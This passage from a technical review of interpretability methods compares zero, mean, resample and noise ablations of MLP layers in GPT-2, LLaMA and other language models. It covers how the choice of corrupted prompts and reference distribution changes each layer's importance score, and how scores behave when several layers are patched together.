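Direct logit attribution calculates, without any intervention, how much the vector that a block writes at the last token adds directly to the final margin. It leaves out any effect the block has by changing the input to later layers. This omission is serious for the first MLP layer, MLP 0. When Guo, Du and Chen held the late layers at their original outputs, most of the effect of swapping MLP 0 disappeared.

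AtP* estimates the effect of a swap without carrying it out. It multiplies the change in a block's output by the gradient of the margin, which is the rate at which the margin responds to very small changes in that output. The estimate is good for small changes, but swapping MLP 0's output may be too large a change. Cancellation between prompts probably isn't the cause, because the experimenters took absolute values before averaging over prompts. MLP 0 ranked between 9th and 14th under other ways of combining the numbers.

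The 9th place under zero ablation is more puzzling, because the appendix says that zero ablation ranks MLP 0 first. The published numbers support the appendix, as long as one averages squared changes:

1. A block's zero score is its swap score minus the reported difference between the two.
2. The most negative difference on factual recall is −0.007, for MLP 11. No block's zero score can therefore exceed its swap score by more than 0.007.
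3. The block in second place under swapping scored at most a third of MLP 0's score, or about 0.06.
4. No other block can then have a zero score above about 0.067, and MLP 0 has 0.078.

The 9th place probably comes from averaging signed changes, which can cancel out across prompts. In a later pruning test, Guo, Du and Chen rank components by the average drop in the margin under zero ablation, and attention block 0 and MLP 8 rank highest. They don't say in the main text how they calculated the 9th place, but this reading would make both ranks correct.

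If so, the move from 9th to 1st is not evidence that swapping finds an MLP layer that zeroing misses. MLP 0 ranks first under both replacements when both are scored by squared changes. Its lead is larger under zeroing, where its score is almost nine times that of attention block 9, compared with 4.5 times under swapping. The choice of replacement does change the score by a factor of 2.2.

The pruning test has the same problem. It keeps a few top-ranked blocks, zeroes all the others at the final token, and measures how well the model still chooses the right answer over the wrong one. The intact model is right 91.2% of the time.

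| Two blocks kept | Accuracy | Share of the logit difference retained |
|---|---|---|
| Top two by swapping (MLP 0, attention block 9) | 70.0% | 78.5% |
| Top two by zeroing (attention block 0, MLP 8) | 57.4% | 26.4% |
| Two at random | 59.5% | 26.7% |

The zero-ablation ranking does no better than chance here, but the test compares squared changes under swapping with signed changes under zeroing. We therefore can't tell whether the replacement value or the scoring rule was responsible. A zero-ablation ranking by squared change would also have kept MLP 0. With eight blocks kept, the two rankings give almost the same accuracy (81.6% and 81.4%), though the swap ranking still retains more of the logit difference.

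### Another task and another model

In the same model, the order of MLP 0's zero and swap scores reverses between tasks. The swap score is higher by 0.103 on factual recall, while the zero score is higher by 0.122 on IOI.

The final token probably explains much of this. MLP 0's input contains little besides the token at its own position and what one attention block has added. IOI prompts end in "to", so a donor prompt is likely to supply nearly the same vector, and swapping changes little, whereas zeroing removes the vector. Factual prompts end in different words, such as "by" and "in" in the Yahoo example, and those words help determine what kind of answer should follow. In donor experiments on the same model, MLP 0's output depends more on which relation the prompt asks about than on its subject, which is consistent with this explanation.

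A researcher who only swapped MLP 0 on IOI could therefore underrate a layer that the model needs, and one who only zeroed it on factual recall would underrate how much its output varies with the prompt. *Beyond Importance* classifies a block as a channel for content if swapping does more harm and as a substrate for the computation if zeroing does. It assigns this label separately for each task, which is necessary because zeroing MLP 0 does more harm on IOI, while swapping it does more harm on factual recall.

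In Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention block 0 has the largest swap score on factual recall, and zeroing it does even more harm. MLP 0 is also among the top three under swapping, but zeroing it does much less harm than swapping it. Its swap score is 5.37 times its zero score, the highest ratio of any block in either model.

A ratio of 5.37 also exceeds the limit for the linear case of the theory behind these labels. That limit is 2, reached when the layer's mean contribution is zero, and matching each prompt with a similar donor should lower the ratio further. MLP 0 in GPT-2 small is slightly above the limit, at 2.2 in one run and 2.3 in the other. Attention block 9 is at about 4, and Qwen's MLP 0 is far above the limit.

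If we drop the error terms from Guo, Du and Chen's equations and solve them for GPT-2's MLP 0, the squared constant comes out at −0.014 times the margin's variance, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The error terms must account for the difference, and nobody can measure them on real data. Swapping does more harm than zeroing, but these scores don't determine how much of an MLP layer's output is content and how much is constant.

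### MLP layers that supply a constant

Some MLP layers come very close to the opposite extreme, where the output hardly varies between prompts and the model can't do without it. The best evidence concerns massive activations, single values in the residual stream thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four among some 40,000 values, always in the same two dimensions of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141.

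They then overwrote these few values once, in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher number means the model predicts text worse. Setting the same values to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary values made no difference.

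These proportions resemble those in the earlier example of a layer that adds about 3 on every prompt, but they are far more extreme. Under the linear formula, the squared change for the largest value in LLaMA2-7B is 330 times as large with zero ablation as with mean ablation. For LLaMA2-13B, where the largest value is −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, the factor is about 7,700.

MLP layers write these values. *House of Cards* (2024) traces them to the intermediate activations inside an MLP layer, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) identifies the layers by examining each block's output separately. The values come from the second layer's MLP in LLaMA2-7B and the fourth layer's MLP in the 13B model (MLP 1 and MLP 3 when counting from 0). Other models have one or two such early blocks. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large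 Language Models* (2026), the residual stream then carries the values forward, and the middle layers produce no new ones. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the original values by writing values of the same size and opposite sign.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also work out how an MLP layer can produce such large numbers. The MLP layers in these models differ from GPT-2's in that they multiply two projections of the input z:

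MLP(z) = W₁ (SiLU(W₂ z) ⊙ W₃ z)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function much like GELU. For the tokens in question SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so every output coordinate is approximately quadratic in z. In the few coordinates that spike, a single direction s accounts for nearly all of the result:

MLP(z)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · z)²

The coefficient λₖ is very large for these coordinates, and s is nearly the same for all of them, so they spike together and in fixed proportions whenever z points along s. Normalisation fixes the length of z, which caps the output and helps explain why the values vary so little.

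#### Not every model needs the constant

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran their replacement test on two models from one family. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated it on many more models and kept the special token that normally marks the beginning of a text. Some of their WikiText perplexities follow.

| Model | Intact | Massive values set to zero | Set to their mean |
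|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, zeroing raised perplexity by at most half a percent. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would break. Models in which the values appear suddenly in the first few layers and then stay flat tend to degrade more, but Gemma-7B is an exception. Setting the values to their means did almost no harm in any model.

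Missing information alone can't explain the largest numbers in the table. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 33,000, the size of Mistral-7B's, would have a perplexity of about 33,000. After zeroing, Mistral-7B's perplexity reaches 26 million, so it must be assigning extremely low probabilities to the right tokens. This is what Li and Janson call spoofing, because zeroing gives the later layers misleading input.

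The collapse under zero ablation shows that a particular trained network has come to rely on a constant, not that language models in general need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress these activations by changing how a model normalises its residual stream, without making it worse at predicting text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with extra learned vectors in their attention blocks don't develop them.

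#### From stream values to MLP scores

Both replacement tests overwrite a few numbers in the stream, not the output of an MLP layer. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) come closer to an ordinary MLP ablation in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, where they zeroed the output of the first MLP layer in LLaMA3 8B at the beginning-of-text token only. The stream at that token is normally at least a hundred times larger than at other tokens, but with the output zeroed it stayed within a factor of two of their size.

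The ablation also removed the model's attention sink, the tendency of many heads to direct most of their attention to the first token. By the researchers' criterion, 85% to 100% of heads in the affected layers normally do this, and none did after the ablation. The researchers measured the residual stream and the attention patterns but not how much worse the model became at predicting text. In some models, such as Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, several layers build up the massive values in stages, and ablating one of these layers has only a partial effect.

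For an MLP layer of this kind, the usual ablations disagree most at the first token. A token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens, so the first one receives none. If every prompt begins with the same beginning-of-text token, the layer's output at that position is the same on every prompt. The mean and any resampled value then equal the original output, so both ablations score zero there however much the model depends on the layer, and only zero ablation can reveal the dependence. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly reports that, after the layer that amplifies the first token, the residual stream at that position points in almost the same direction whatever the input.

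This holds only if the experimenter averages each position separately. Averaging over all positions in a 4,096-token text would shrink a value of 2,557 at the first token to about 0.6, if the other positions averaged near zero. Replacing the first token's value with 0.6 is practically zero ablation, though the experimenter would report it as mean ablation. Owen and colleagues avoided the problem by computing one mean for starting tokens and another for all other tokens.

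GPT-2 small also has such a layer, MLP 0. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) show in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that it turns the encoding of the first position into a vector with a few very large values, which later attention heads respond to. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position, over the layers where the sink is strong. It was 0.563 in the intact model and 0.283 when they skipped every MLP layer.

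They also swapped the positional signal in MLP 0's output between the first and second positions, which reduced attention to the first position to 0.035. Swapping the raw position encodings in the same place left it at 0.557. The later layers must therefore be responding to the positional signal MLP 0 produces, not to the raw encodings.

The scores for MLP 0 in *Beyond Importance* reflect none of this, because Guo, Du and Chen intervened only at the final token. Zeroing MLP 0 at every position would remove both its contribution to the answer at the last token and its part in the attention sink, and a single score would combine the two effects. How much the effect on the sink would add to that score is uncertain. Zeroing the massive values barely affected GPT-2's perplexity, perhaps because later MLP layers process the position encoding in a similar but weaker way, as Ran-Milo and colleagues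 observed.

### Similar rankings, different sizes

Switching from zero to mean ablation can change layers' scores a lot while leaving their order almost intact. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, compared the two methods in five small language models that divide a transformer's work between two streams, one that stores context for later tokens and one that predicts the next token. Kim removed one layer at a time from one stream, first by zeroing its contribution and then by replacing it with averages from 256 held-out texts, and measured the rise in loss.

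The two methods ranked the layers similarly, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 1.00. Each method gave larger estimates than the other in some cases, as the results for the first layer of each stream show.

| Model | Context stream, zero | Context stream, mean | Prediction stream, zero | Prediction stream, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 3.45 | 0.80 | 4.28 | 3.27 |
| Two-tower, 12 + 12 layers | 4.59 | 8.33 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
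| Sequential, 12 + 12 layers | 3.85 | 6.16 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Two-tower, 6 + 6 layers | 5.71 | 6.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Sequential, 6 + 6 layers | 3.79 | 4.03 | 2.05 | 0.86 |

In the four models with separate weights for each stream, mean ablation does more harm than zero ablation in the context stream and less in the prediction stream. Mean ablation removes differences between positions, as Kim points out, but it also adds a nonzero vector, so there is no general reason to expect it to be milder. Kim therefore trusts the relative importance of layers more than the absolute harm from removing them.

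That advice is sensible, with some reservations for MLP layers. Kim removed the attention block and the MLP layer together in this comparison, so the correlations don't show that MLP layers alone would keep their order. Removing the first layer also does so much damage in most of these models that any reasonable method would rank it near the top, which raises the correlation without testing whether the methods agree on layers of similar importance. In a stream of six layers, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.89. With a correlation of 0.86, zero and mean ablation could therefore still disagree about which of two similar layers matters more.

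## Choosing the corrupted prompts and the reference distribution

Patching between two prompts reveals only computation that differs between them. If an MLP layer writes the same vector on both, replacing one copy with the other changes nothing, and the layer scores zero however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with Merkel or Biden. It misses components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, because both prompts have these features.

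Under resample ablation, an MLP layer's score depends on what the experimenter changes in the prompt. Under mean ablation, it depends on the choice of source prompts, because the average keeps whatever they have in common.

### What a pair of prompts can show

An MLP layer's only input is the residual stream at its own position, and in GPT-style models that stream depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. All MLP outputs before the first changed token are therefore identical in the clean and corrupted runs. If the clean prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and the corrupted prompt has 1701 instead of 1732, patching any MLP layer at "war" or "lasted" has no effect. At positions after the changed token, an MLP layer's output differs only if attention has brought in information that depends on the change.

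Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer's MLP combines the two words and promotes "Prize". If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, noising either the head or the neuron stops the model from predicting "Prize". If it replaces only "Peace", the head still copies "Nobel", so noising the head has no effect, even though the model can't predict "Prize" without it. The neuron's value changes whichever word the experimenter replaces. Running both corrupted prompts would show that the head depends on the first word and the neuron on both.

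For the IOI prompt, whose names run "John and Mary … John", Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions and what each one traces.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name but not its position, since it still comes second |
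| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of the above |

A name should still come next under all of these corruptions, so an MLP layer that contributes only to predicting that a name comes next will score near zero with each of them.

The choice of token can determine which components researchers find, as Zhang and Nanda showed for the attention heads in GPT-2 small. They first replaced the second "John" with "Mary". Using logit difference as the patching metric, they found three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, but only one of the three main heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they found all three copying heads and none of the steering heads. They recommend trying several corruptions where the task allows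 it. No matching experiment exists for MLP layers on IOI, but the same reasoning applies to them.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes to the prompt when looking for relevant components, because a small change narrows down what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of changes that together vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

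### Donor experiments on MLP 0

*Beyond Importance* applies the rule directly to an MLP layer. Guo, Du and Chen selected 47 subjects with at least three relations each in their data. A relation is the kind of fact a prompt asks for, such as "X is a citizen of" or "X performs". From 150 of these prompts, they formed three groups of 141 pairs. For each pair, they replaced the output of GPT-2 small's MLP 0 at the final token with its output on the donor prompt. They scored the swaps as in their main experiment, by the scaled squared change in the margin.

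| Donor prompt | Swap score of MLP 0 |
|---|---|
| Different subject, different relation | 0.214 |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 |

A donor with the same relation cuts MLP 0's score by 62%, while one with the same subject cuts it by only 20%. For attention block 9, a donor with the same subject lowers the score from 0.067 to 0.014, while one with the same relation makes little difference. An experimenter who patched only between prompts about the same relation would therefore miss much of MLP 0's effect.

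The three scores also allow a rough breakdown. Guo, Du and Chen model the layer's output as a sum of independent parts, one set by the relation, one by the subject and one by everything else. Call their contributions to the score R, S and W. A part drops out of the score when the donor shares it, so

R + W = 0.172

S + W = 0.081

R + S + W = 0.214

This gives R = 0.133, S = 0.042 and W = 0.039. By this estimate, the relation accounts for about 62% of the largest score and the subject for about 20%. The breakdown is only approximate because the linear theory behind the sum failed to fit this layer's swap and zero scores.

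The experiment doesn't show whether MLP 0 responds to the relation or just to the last word. The layer's input at the final token contains little besides that token, and prompts about the same relation tend to end in the same word. Prompt pairs such as "X was born in" and "X works in" could separate the two explanations, because they express different relations but end in the same word.

Uneven matching could also have exaggerated the role of the relation in the MLP 0 result. The margins of the two prompts differ more in the same-subject pairs than in the same-relation pairs, with a median difference 1.63 times as large, and the more loosely matched same-subject pairs gave the higher score for MLP 0. *Beyond Importance* argues that the uneven matching makes this result conservative, but that reasoning fits attention block 9, where the same-subject pairs gave the lower score.

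The bias is probably small, because the closeness of the match hardly affects MLP 0's score. Guo, Du and Chen normally draw each donor from the ten prompts most similar in margin and in how strongly each layer contributes to it. When they varied the choice from the single nearest prompt to a random one, the score stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 and showed no trend. Just redrawing donors from the ten nearest prompts changed it from 0.170 to 0.152. For this layer, matching the margin matters much less than matching the relation.

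#### Random donors, another task and noise

In a separate test on 500 factual prompts, Guo, Du and Chen took the replacement from four different sources.

| Replacement for MLP 0's output | Score | 95% interval | Margins that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.13 to 0.24 | 13.2% |
| Random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 14.0% |
| IOI prompt | 0.196 | 0.17 to 0.23 | 18.4% |
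| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 10.6% |

The three real outputs do about the same damage. The output from an IOI prompt is no more harmful than the output from another factual prompt, even though IOI prompts don't test factual recall. This fits the idea that MLP 0 mainly encodes the last word, since one wrong word may be about as bad as another. For attention block 9, however, switching from matched factual donors to IOI donors nearly doubles the score, from 0.044 to 0.083.

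Noise does about half as much damage as a real output, probably because later layers process a real output as information about the prompt but extract less information from a random vector. But the comparison depends on the size of the noise, since a large enough random vector would disrupt almost any model.

The mix of prompts affects the score more than any of these choices. With matched donors, the score is 0.93 on prompts that ask who owns something, 0.57 on prompts about a person's occupation and 0.35 on prompts about genre. Only 11 of the 22 relations with at least ten prompts score above 0.10. The individual figures are uncertain because some relations have few prompts, but the overall score of 0.181 is an average of very different values. A data set with more questions about ownership would make MLP 0 look more important, even with the same model and method.

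### Noise on the subject or a similar subject

Noise has been used for longer to corrupt the prompt itself. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to middle MLP layers by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer), then restoring clean values inside the model to see which ones brought the answer back. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings.

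Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar subject. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and the same sentence about Don Shula (football). The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%. In each trial, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject, then restored the clean MLP outputs at its last token, usually in five neighbouring layers at once. Restoring several layers together can itself raise the peak effect.

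When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. The peak was hardly noticeable when they replaced the subject with a similar one. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Restoring the first few layers had a large effect with both kinds of corruption, which they attribute to MLP 0's strong influence on GPT-2's output regardless of the task.

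The rule about shared computation may explain part of the gap. When Don Shula replaces Honus Wagner, the subject is still a sportsman. An MLP layer that identifies the subject as a sportsman therefore produces much the same output in both runs, and restoring its clean output has little effect. Noise can destroy the information that the subject is a sportsman, so restoring the layer's clean output may help a lot. If this explanation is right, the noise experiment measures more of what the MLP layers contribute, including computation unrelated to telling one sportsman from another.

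#### Evidence that noise takes the model off-distribution

Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause. This kind of noise never occurs in training, so it may disrupt the model's normal computation as well as remove information about the subject. Their evidence comes from the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name into the answer put 0.58 of their attention on that name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", "John" became the right answer and the heads' attention moved to it as usual. When they added noise to that token instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

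They then restored the clean values of the heads that pass the copying heads information about which name to avoid. This recovered the full logit difference after a replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). If the noise had only removed the information that these heads carry, restoring them should have recovered the full difference. The noise probably also corrupted information that reaches the copying heads by other routes.

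A head in the first layer also showed signs of disruption. It helps with IOI on clean prompts by detecting the repeated name, but with noise it scored as harmful on two of the three measures. This head reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. It concerns attention heads in a smaller model, so it doesn't show that noise distorted the MLP results in GPT-2 XL. They say they do not claim the noise results are "illusory or overly inflated", but they warn that noise could produce unreliable results and recommend replacing tokens whenever a suitable pair of prompts exists.

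The difference is reversed for arithmetic, which supports their caution. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two solved arithmetic problems followed by a third to complete. They corrupted the two numbers in the third problem and restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers with random ones gave effects up to four times as concentrated as those from noise. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. So no fixed correction would make noise scores comparable with replacement scores.

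Corrupting prompts with noise also requires choosing how much noise to add. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves little for patching to restore. They reported in 2024 that few researchers had recently used this method.

#### Replacing the subject with a trained constant

Li and Janson applied optimal ablation to the subject, replacing its token embeddings with a constant vector. They trained the vector on 60% of their factual prompts so that the model would do as well as possible once they had restored the component under test. They tested it on the remaining 40%. In GPT-2 XL, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6% on clean test prompts, 12.3% after noise was added to the subject's embeddings and 8.7% after the constant replaced them. Although training favours constants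 that do little harm, the constant probably lowers the probability further because it contains nothing about the particular subject, whereas adding noise leaves part of the original embedding in place.

The next table gives the share of the lost probability that clean MLP outputs recovered, with five neighbouring layers restored at a time.

| Where MLP outputs were restored | Subject corrupted by noise | Subject replaced by a trained constant |
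|---|---|---|
| All subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| Last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

With noise, restoring only the last subject token recovers 57% as much as restoring all the subject tokens, compared with 32% with the constant. Li and Janson take this as evidence against Meng and colleagues' claim that the last subject token is a uniquely important site for MLP layers 10 to 20. Earlier tokens in the subject's name may matter more than researchers had thought.

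Replacing the subject with a similar one or with a trained constant weakens the effect at the last subject token, so that effect seems to depend partly on the noise. But when Li and Janson restored every subject token, the MLP layers recovered as much with the constant as with noise. The choice of corruption therefore changed the apparent location of the MLP layers' contribution more than its apparent size. Perhaps restoring only the last subject token is enough under noise because traces of the subject survive at the earlier tokens.

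The constant can also raise a score. For a window of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt, it raised the peak from 20.2% to 42.6%.

### Changing the start year to 01

In the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues isolated the comparison between two years by changing a single token. They replaced the last two digits of the start year, such as the 32 in 1732, with 01. If an MLP layer normally promotes years after 32, its output on the corrupted prompt promotes years after 01, many of which are wrong for the clean prompt.

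They first patched each component's direct contribution to the logits at the final token, leaving the inputs to later layers unchanged. On 490 prompts, MLPs 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9 had the largest effects. They then compared each MLP layer's direct effect with its effect through later MLP layers.

| Layer | Drop in performance, direct contribution patched | Drop in performance, contribution through later MLPs patched |
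|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can contribute only directly. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each MLP's output by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits to see which years it promotes. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 of these years. MLP 8 shows no such pattern, which fits its mostly indirect role. Measuring only direct contributions would have underestimated its importance.

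As a check, they ran most of the model on the 01 prompts and gave the original start year only to these four MLP layers and a few attention heads, along the connections they had identified. The score was 72.7%, which is 89.5% of the intact model's score. When they swapped the two sets of prompts, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model now favoured invalid years.

The negative score shows that 01 is not a neutral replacement. As Li and Janson say, it makes all two-digit completions equally valid, but GPT-2 doesn't assign them equal probability. Its probabilities drop off 15 to 20 years after the start year, so an output taken from a 01 prompt mostly promotes years early in the century. Nearly all of those years are wrong for a prompt about 1741 but right for one about 1703. The late MLP layers' scores therefore include the harm done by misleading information, and they depend on the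 start years in the data set. Hanna and colleagues chose 01 partly because it causes larger errors, which makes the relevant components easier to find.

This corruption can't identify MLP layers that help the model recognise that two digits should come next, since that is true of both prompts. It is also a poor test of early MLP layers at the final token, which is "17" in both prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that the heads carrying the start year to that token are in layers 5 to 9, so the MLP outputs at that token before layer 5 are probably almost the same in both runs. Their low scores may therefore reflect the choice of prompts rather than a lack of importance.

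Results from one kind of sentence may not carry over to another, even when the task is the same. Hanna and colleagues identified components GPT-2 uses to complete sentences about how long something lasted, then tested them on continuing a list of increasing years. Those components recovered only 67.8% of performance on the list, but adding MLP 7 and two attention heads raised this to 90.3%. Testing only the sentences about duration would make MLP 7 look dispensable.

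Zhang and Nanda later tried both 01 prompts and noise on this task, but only for attention heads. With the 01 prompts, they identified several of the heads that Hanna and colleagues had found. Noise gave a mostly different set that was hard to interpret.

### Reference sets for means

Mean ablation doesn't pair each prompt with another, but the experimenter still has to decide which prompts to average over. In the linear case, if the layer's contribution has mean m and variance s² on the task prompts and mean k on the reference set, the earlier formula gives an average squared change of

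s² + (k − m)²

If the reference set consists of task prompts, the reference mean k equals the task mean m, and only the task variance s² remains. Using a mean over general text adds (k − m)², the squared difference between the layer's average contributions on general text and on the task.

For example, a layer might add 3 to the score on every IOI prompt because a name should come next. Replacing its output with the mean over IOI prompts would keep that contribution, so the layer's estimated importance would be zero. If the layer adds nothing on ordinary text, using the mean over ordinary text gives an importance of 9 (3²), the same as zero ablation. If it adds −2 on ordinary text, that mean gives 25 (5²). A general mean can therefore change the score more than zero ablation does, even though it is an average of real outputs.

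The better reference set depends on what the researcher wants to explain, as does the choice between zero and the mean, so researchers should state which set they used. Li and Janson's IOI comparison doesn't help to choose between task prompts and general text, because their mean and counterfactual mean come from the same sentences with different names and so preserve the same structure.

The choice of reference distribution can matter even among task prompts. In the linear case, mean ablation does half as much damage as resampling from the same set of prompts. The donor scores for MLP 0 would then imply a mean-ablation score of about 0.107 if the mean is taken over mixed relations, but only 0.04 if it is taken within each relation. Guo, Du and Chen averaged over all relations at the final token and measured 0.103. Averaging within each relation would probably have made the layer look much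 less important, because each mean would preserve information about the requested relation.

#### One mean per position or one overall

The experimenter can also use a separate average for each token position or one average for all positions. A single average removes differences between positions, which adds (m̄ − mₜ)² to the squared change at position t, where mₜ is the layer's mean contribution at that position and m̄ is its mean over all positions. For example, a layer that always contributes 4 at the first of ten positions and 0 at the others has an overall mean of 0.4. Substituting 0.4 at the first position gives a squared change of 12.96, while substituting that position's own mean gives zero. Massive activations at the first token are an extreme case of this effect.

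Separate averages for each position work best when all prompts have the same structure. In the greater-than prompts, each position has the same role in the sentence, so the average at the third word always covers outputs for "lasted". The 15 IOI templates differ in wording and length, so the average at the tenth token mixes outputs for unrelated words. Aligning the prompts by role, for instance by matching the repeated name or the final token, is often better.

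Misaligned tokens are an even bigger problem for resampling than for mean ablation, because resampling inserts the output for one particular wrong word instead of a blend. Li and Janson searched for circuits separately under each ablation method and measured the loss from replacing everything outside each circuit. On IOI, the loss was 1.779 with resampled values and 0.264 with means, a ratio of almost 7. On greater-than, which has only one template, the losses were 0.056 and 0.033, a ratio of 1.7. They attribute the high resampling loss on IOI to the mismatched tokens.

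In some tasks, prompts can't be aligned position by position. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, and reordering two sentences or misspelling a word causes similar problems. Li and Janson argue that work on ordinary text will need replacement values that don't depend on position. A single mean or trained constant is therefore practical, but the score then includes the effect of losing positional information.

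#### When a mean reveals the prompt

When prompts differ in length, as they do in IOI, and a separate mean is computed for each position, the means for the last positions may come from very few prompts. If the tested prompt is one of them, the mean includes part of the output that the ablation is supposed to remove.

Suppose n prompts reach a position, including the one under test. The mean then contains 1/n of that prompt's own output. In the linear case, the average squared change is

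s²(1 − 1/n)

With 100 prompts, the score is 1% too low. With two, it is 50% too low, and with one it is zero because the mean is the original output. The error is greatest at the end of the longest prompts, where the model gives its answer and many studies measure MLP layers.

Leaving the tested prompt out of the average prevents this, but with few prompts it makes the score too high. An average over n other prompts varies from one sample to the next, so the squared change becomes s²(1 + 1/n). With two other prompts, the score is 50% too high.

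Similar prompts can also leak information into the mean. If every prompt long enough to reach the last few positions uses the same template, the mean at those positions contains information about the template's wording, even if the tested prompt is left out of the average. Adding more prompts from that template won't fix this. The experimenter needs to add other templates of the same length or pool the late positions into one average, as Li and Janson did, though pooling removes some differences between those positions.

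## Patching one MLP layer or several together

After choosing a replacement value and its source prompts, an experimenter still has to decide how many layers to overwrite at once. In the IOI study, GPT-2 small still did well when Wang and colleagues knocked out any one MLP layer after the first, but failed when they knocked out all eleven. The layers' effects could simply add up. If each of the eleven layers added 0.3 to the average logit difference of 3.56, losing one would leave 3.26 and losing all of them would leave 0.26. But the layers could also compensate for one another, and then the joint effect could not be inferred from eleven small individual scores.

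Scores based on squared changes fail to add up even in the first case. Suppose two ablations change the logit difference by d₁ and d₂ on their own and by d₁ + d₂ together. The joint squared change is then

(d₁ + d₂)² = d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂

If removing any one of eleven layers changes the output by 0.3, and these effects add, removing all eleven changes it by 3.3. Squaring gives each layer a score of 0.09, or 0.99 in total, but gives the joint removal a score of 10.89. A joint score above the sum of the individual scores is therefore evidence that the layers interact only if the gap remains when the experimenter compares unsquared changes.

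### Two layers that each suffice, and two that must work together

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a late attention head reads the city from the end of the subject's name and copies it to the last token of the prompt. Two MLP layers, P and Q, supply the city, and neither reads the other's output. The logit difference is 4 if the head copies the city and 0 if it doesn't. In one version of the model, either layer alone writes everything the head needs, while in the other each layer writes half of it.

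| | Either layer suffices | The head needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from noising one layer | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of the two single drops | 0 | 8 |
| Drop from noising both | 4 | 4 |
| Gain from denoising one layer | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single gains | 8 | 0 |
| Gain from denoising both | 4 | 4 |

These are again Heimersheim and Nanda's toy cases, with a redundant pair of MLP layers in the first column and a pair that must work together in the second. When noising or denoising a single layer has an effect, that effect is as large as patching both layers, so the two single-layer scores sum to twice the joint score.

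Write Y(p, q) for the logit difference, with 1 for a layer's clean output and 0 for its corrupted output. The joint effect is J = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), and the interaction is

I = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

If P and Q carry the whole difference between the two prompts, the drops from noising each one alone sum to J + I, and the gains from denoising each one alone sum to J − I. The interaction I is −4 for the redundant pair and +4 for the other pair. It is zero only when the two effects add, in which case both sums equal J.

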